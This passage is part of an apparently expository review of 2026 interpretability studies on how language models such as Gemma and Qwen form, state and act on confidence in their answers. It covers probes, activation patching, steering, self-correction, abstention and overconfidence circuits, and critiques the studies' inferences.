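Kumaran and colleagues then tested whether the stored assessment was just a summary of token probability. They computed six measures from the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens: the average, the lowest, the highest, the variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together they explained 10.0% of the variance in Gemma's ratings. A linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of a model's activity to make a prediction, explained a further 38% when applied to the activity at the line break.

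Token probability was nevertheless a good sign of accuracy. The average log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for Gemma's ratings. The ratings therefore made little use of a signal that predicted accuracy at least as well as they did.

The researchers also intervened at the colon after "Answer", the last token before the answer begins. Activity there determines the probabilities for the answer's first token, so a first-order readout of confidence should depend on it. But steering, patching and averaging at this token all left the ratings unchanged. Together with the variance figures, this favours a second-order account, in which the model evaluates how well the finished answer fits the question.

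The comparison between 10% and 38% exaggerates how clearly the two accounts differ. The 10% comes from six numbers, while the 38% comes from thousands of activations in the same run that produces the rating. Because those activations are partway to the rating, they should predict it well, whatever it is based on. The 38% was also measured at layer 40, well after the layers where changing the line break had the most effect, so some of what the probe found there may not influence the rating. Kumaran and colleagues found that probes could predict confidence from the token after the line break, where interventions had no effect.

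The six measures also don't cover every kind of generation difficulty. They don't include sampling agreement or the number of rival answers, and they make an answer look harder to generate when its probability is split among several wordings. If Gemma rated such an answer highly because no rival was nearly as probable, its confidence would reflect a form of ease that the log-probabilities of one wording largely don't capture. Adding sampling agreement to the regression would test this.

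The null result at the launching token, the colon, also leaves open the possibility that the model uses some information about how easily it generated the answer. When an answer has several tokens, the probabilities of the later ones come from activity at the earlier answer tokens, not at the colon. The line break draws on the answer tokens, and steering at the last of them did change the ratings.

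Most of the findings held when Kumaran and colleagues asked for a number instead of a category, switched to mathematics or multiple-choice questions, or used the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. They partly held for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. Patching and swapping activity at the line break worked in Magistral, but averaging it out had no effect, probably because the model's reasoning trace also carried information about confidence. The researchers regard stored confidence as the main route to a rating, but not the only one. The trivia answers were typically a few tokens long, so a model may assess an essay or a long proof differently.

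### Rejecting its own answers

A second-order evaluation should let a model notice some of its mistakes. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues tested this in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) by showing Gemma its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions and asking whether each was correct. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

They argue that a first-order system could not reject an answer chosen by greedy decoding, since that answer had the highest probability. This claim is too strong, because the most probable answer can still have a low probability.

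Their figures for wrong answers alone are better evidence. A first-order model should reject the wrong answers to which it gave the lowest probability. But log-probability did not predict which wrong answers Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.481), while Gemma's earlier stated confidence did (0.737). A score derived from activity at the line break was also almost uncorrelated with log-probability among wrong answers (0.02), and only weakly correlated with it across all answers (0.21).

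Patching confirmed that this activity can influence the verdict. After the researchers damaged the answer's tokens, restoring the activity at the line break recovered about 74% of Gemma's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But in an undamaged run, replacing the line break's activity with its average had no effect, because the last token of the answer carried much of the same information. At some layers, replacing the activity at both tokens did more damage than replacing it at the last answer token alone.

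Gemma also answered each question a second time, which raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. When it replaced a wrong answer, neither its stated confidence nor its log-probabilities predicted whether the new answer would be right. Activity at the line break did predict this, weakly in Gemma (0.614) and better in Qwen 2.5 7B (0.774). This suggests that the evaluation draws on some information the model did not use in its first answer.

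### Confidence and the decision to abstain

If confidence signals matter to a model's behaviour, they should influence whether it answers at all. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. They first measured the models' confidence, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

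Confidence computed from token probabilities predicted GPT-4o's abstentions far better than question difficulty did. In all four models, adding verbalized confidence improved the prediction further, even though it was worse than token-probability confidence at identifying correct answers. Generation difficulty therefore seems to be one of at least two signals that influence the decision to abstain.

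To test causation, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time under the strongest steering towards high confidence. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift in probability from the abstention option to the real answers.

That percentage is less informative than it looks, because under greedy decoding the model abstains exactly when the abstention option has the highest probability, so shifting probability away from that option is nearly the same as abstaining less. The steering pattern was also built from the gap between the best answer and the abstention option. The experiment shows that an internal direction controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence in the answer, separate from willingness to answer.

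The steering took place at the token just before the answer, where steering had not changed confidence ratings on trivia questions. These results need not conflict. On a multiple-choice question, the model has read every option by that token, so it can already compare them, and it can abstain with its next token. On an open question, it does not yet have a finished answer to evaluate. Probes at this token explained up to 39% of the variance in the confidence Gemma later stated on the multiple-choice questions, so the null result may apply mainly to open questions.

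A follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), casts doubt on how much the evaluation concerns truth. Eight models answered questions, rated their confidence, and then decided whether to give each answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Log-probability predicted both about equally well.

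Kumaran then took the stated confidence of four non-reasoning models and removed the part that log-probability could predict. The remainder still predicted the models' decisions (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether their answers were correct (0.49). If that holds generally, verbalized confidence differs from token probability largely because it also reflects the model's tendency to stand by an answer. The analysis treats log-probability as the best available measure of the evidence for an answer, an assumption that fits these models better than reasoning models. In reasoning models, stated confidence identified correct answers better than log-probability did in four of seven comparisons.

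The same pattern appeared inside Gemma 4 31B. At the token after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, a probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Kumaran also separated a direction linked to stated confidence from one linked to log-probability. Steering along either direction changed how often the model abstained. A signal related to generation difficulty can therefore affect behaviour, even if it contributes little to what the model states.

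Token probability also predicts accuracy beyond what a question's difficulty explains. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed models simple images, such as two patches that differed in contrast. They kept the difficulty fixed while varying irrelevant details like position. Among equally difficult images, Qwen 2.5 7B was right more often when its token probabilities favoured the chosen answer more strongly. When it made a mistake on an easy image, this preference tended to be weak. When the models could abstain, they withheld low-confidence answers, which raised accuracy on the rest almost to the maximum. In complex visual reasoning, the strength of the preference still predicted accuracy beyond difficulty, but the pattern for errors disappeared.

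### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

Gemma's acceptance of most of its wrong answers raises the question of why models are so confident in them. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. After a model answered wrongly, they replaced its answer in the prompt with the correct one, changed nothing else, and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 99. In some cases, the model's preference for high numbers over low ones fell sharply, meaning it was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one.

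Zhao and colleagues traced this difference to a small part of each network, mainly in the middle and late layers. Removing 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. In each model, the ten most important components were largely the same across three sets of questions.

Fluency could explain why a model is more confident in its own wrong answer than in the true one, because it produced the wrong answer more readily. But the researchers had selected these cases because confidence fell when they supplied the true answer, and on other questions it rose. In further tests, the components responded to whatever answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether it was correct. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the components may impose high confidence by default, which would not require a signal of ease.

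*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) provides evidence that Qwen3-4B writes assertively by default, unless certain internal features override this. Intervening on those features also affected its numerical confidence and whether it abstained.

Steering the ten main components reduced calibration error on questions about obscure facts from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama. Calibration error can fall without the models getting better at recognising their mistakes. Zhao and colleagues caution that these components are only part of the system that produces confidence.

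Other studies also find a gap between a model's stated confidence and the information in its internal activity. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted probes to Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 85% of the variance in its stated confidence and 55% of the variance in its accuracy. The two probes relied on almost unrelated directions in the activity. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) used probes to find a well-calibrated signal in a forecasting model, which the model's stated probabilities distorted. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that telling models to reflect their internal probabilities did not by itself make their stated confidence follow them, though that study did not test causes.

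### Changing ease itself

Kelley and Lindsay made an answer come more easily to people and then measured their confidence in it. None of these studies did the same with models. Steering Gemma 4 along the direction linked to log-probability came closest, but that experiment changed a signal after the answer was complete, and it measured abstention rather than confidence.

A second-order evaluation could still use fluency. In people, it can use cues about how a decision was made, and experiments have identified how easily the answer came as one of them. Kumaran leaves open whether models use something similar, such as ease of generation or how strongly an answer matches a familiar pattern. The cues behind a model's evaluation are mostly unknown.

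A researcher could copy the human design by placing a wrong name in a list before the question and telling the model that the names are random. If the list made the name more probable and raised the model's confidence in it, the researcher could then transfer the model's activity at the line break into a run without the list in which the model gave the same answer. A higher rating in that run would suggest that the stored assessment reflected the extra ease. If the list made the name more probable but left the rating unchanged, the model would have kept the extra ease from raising its confidence, which Kelley and Lindsay's participants could not do even after a warning.
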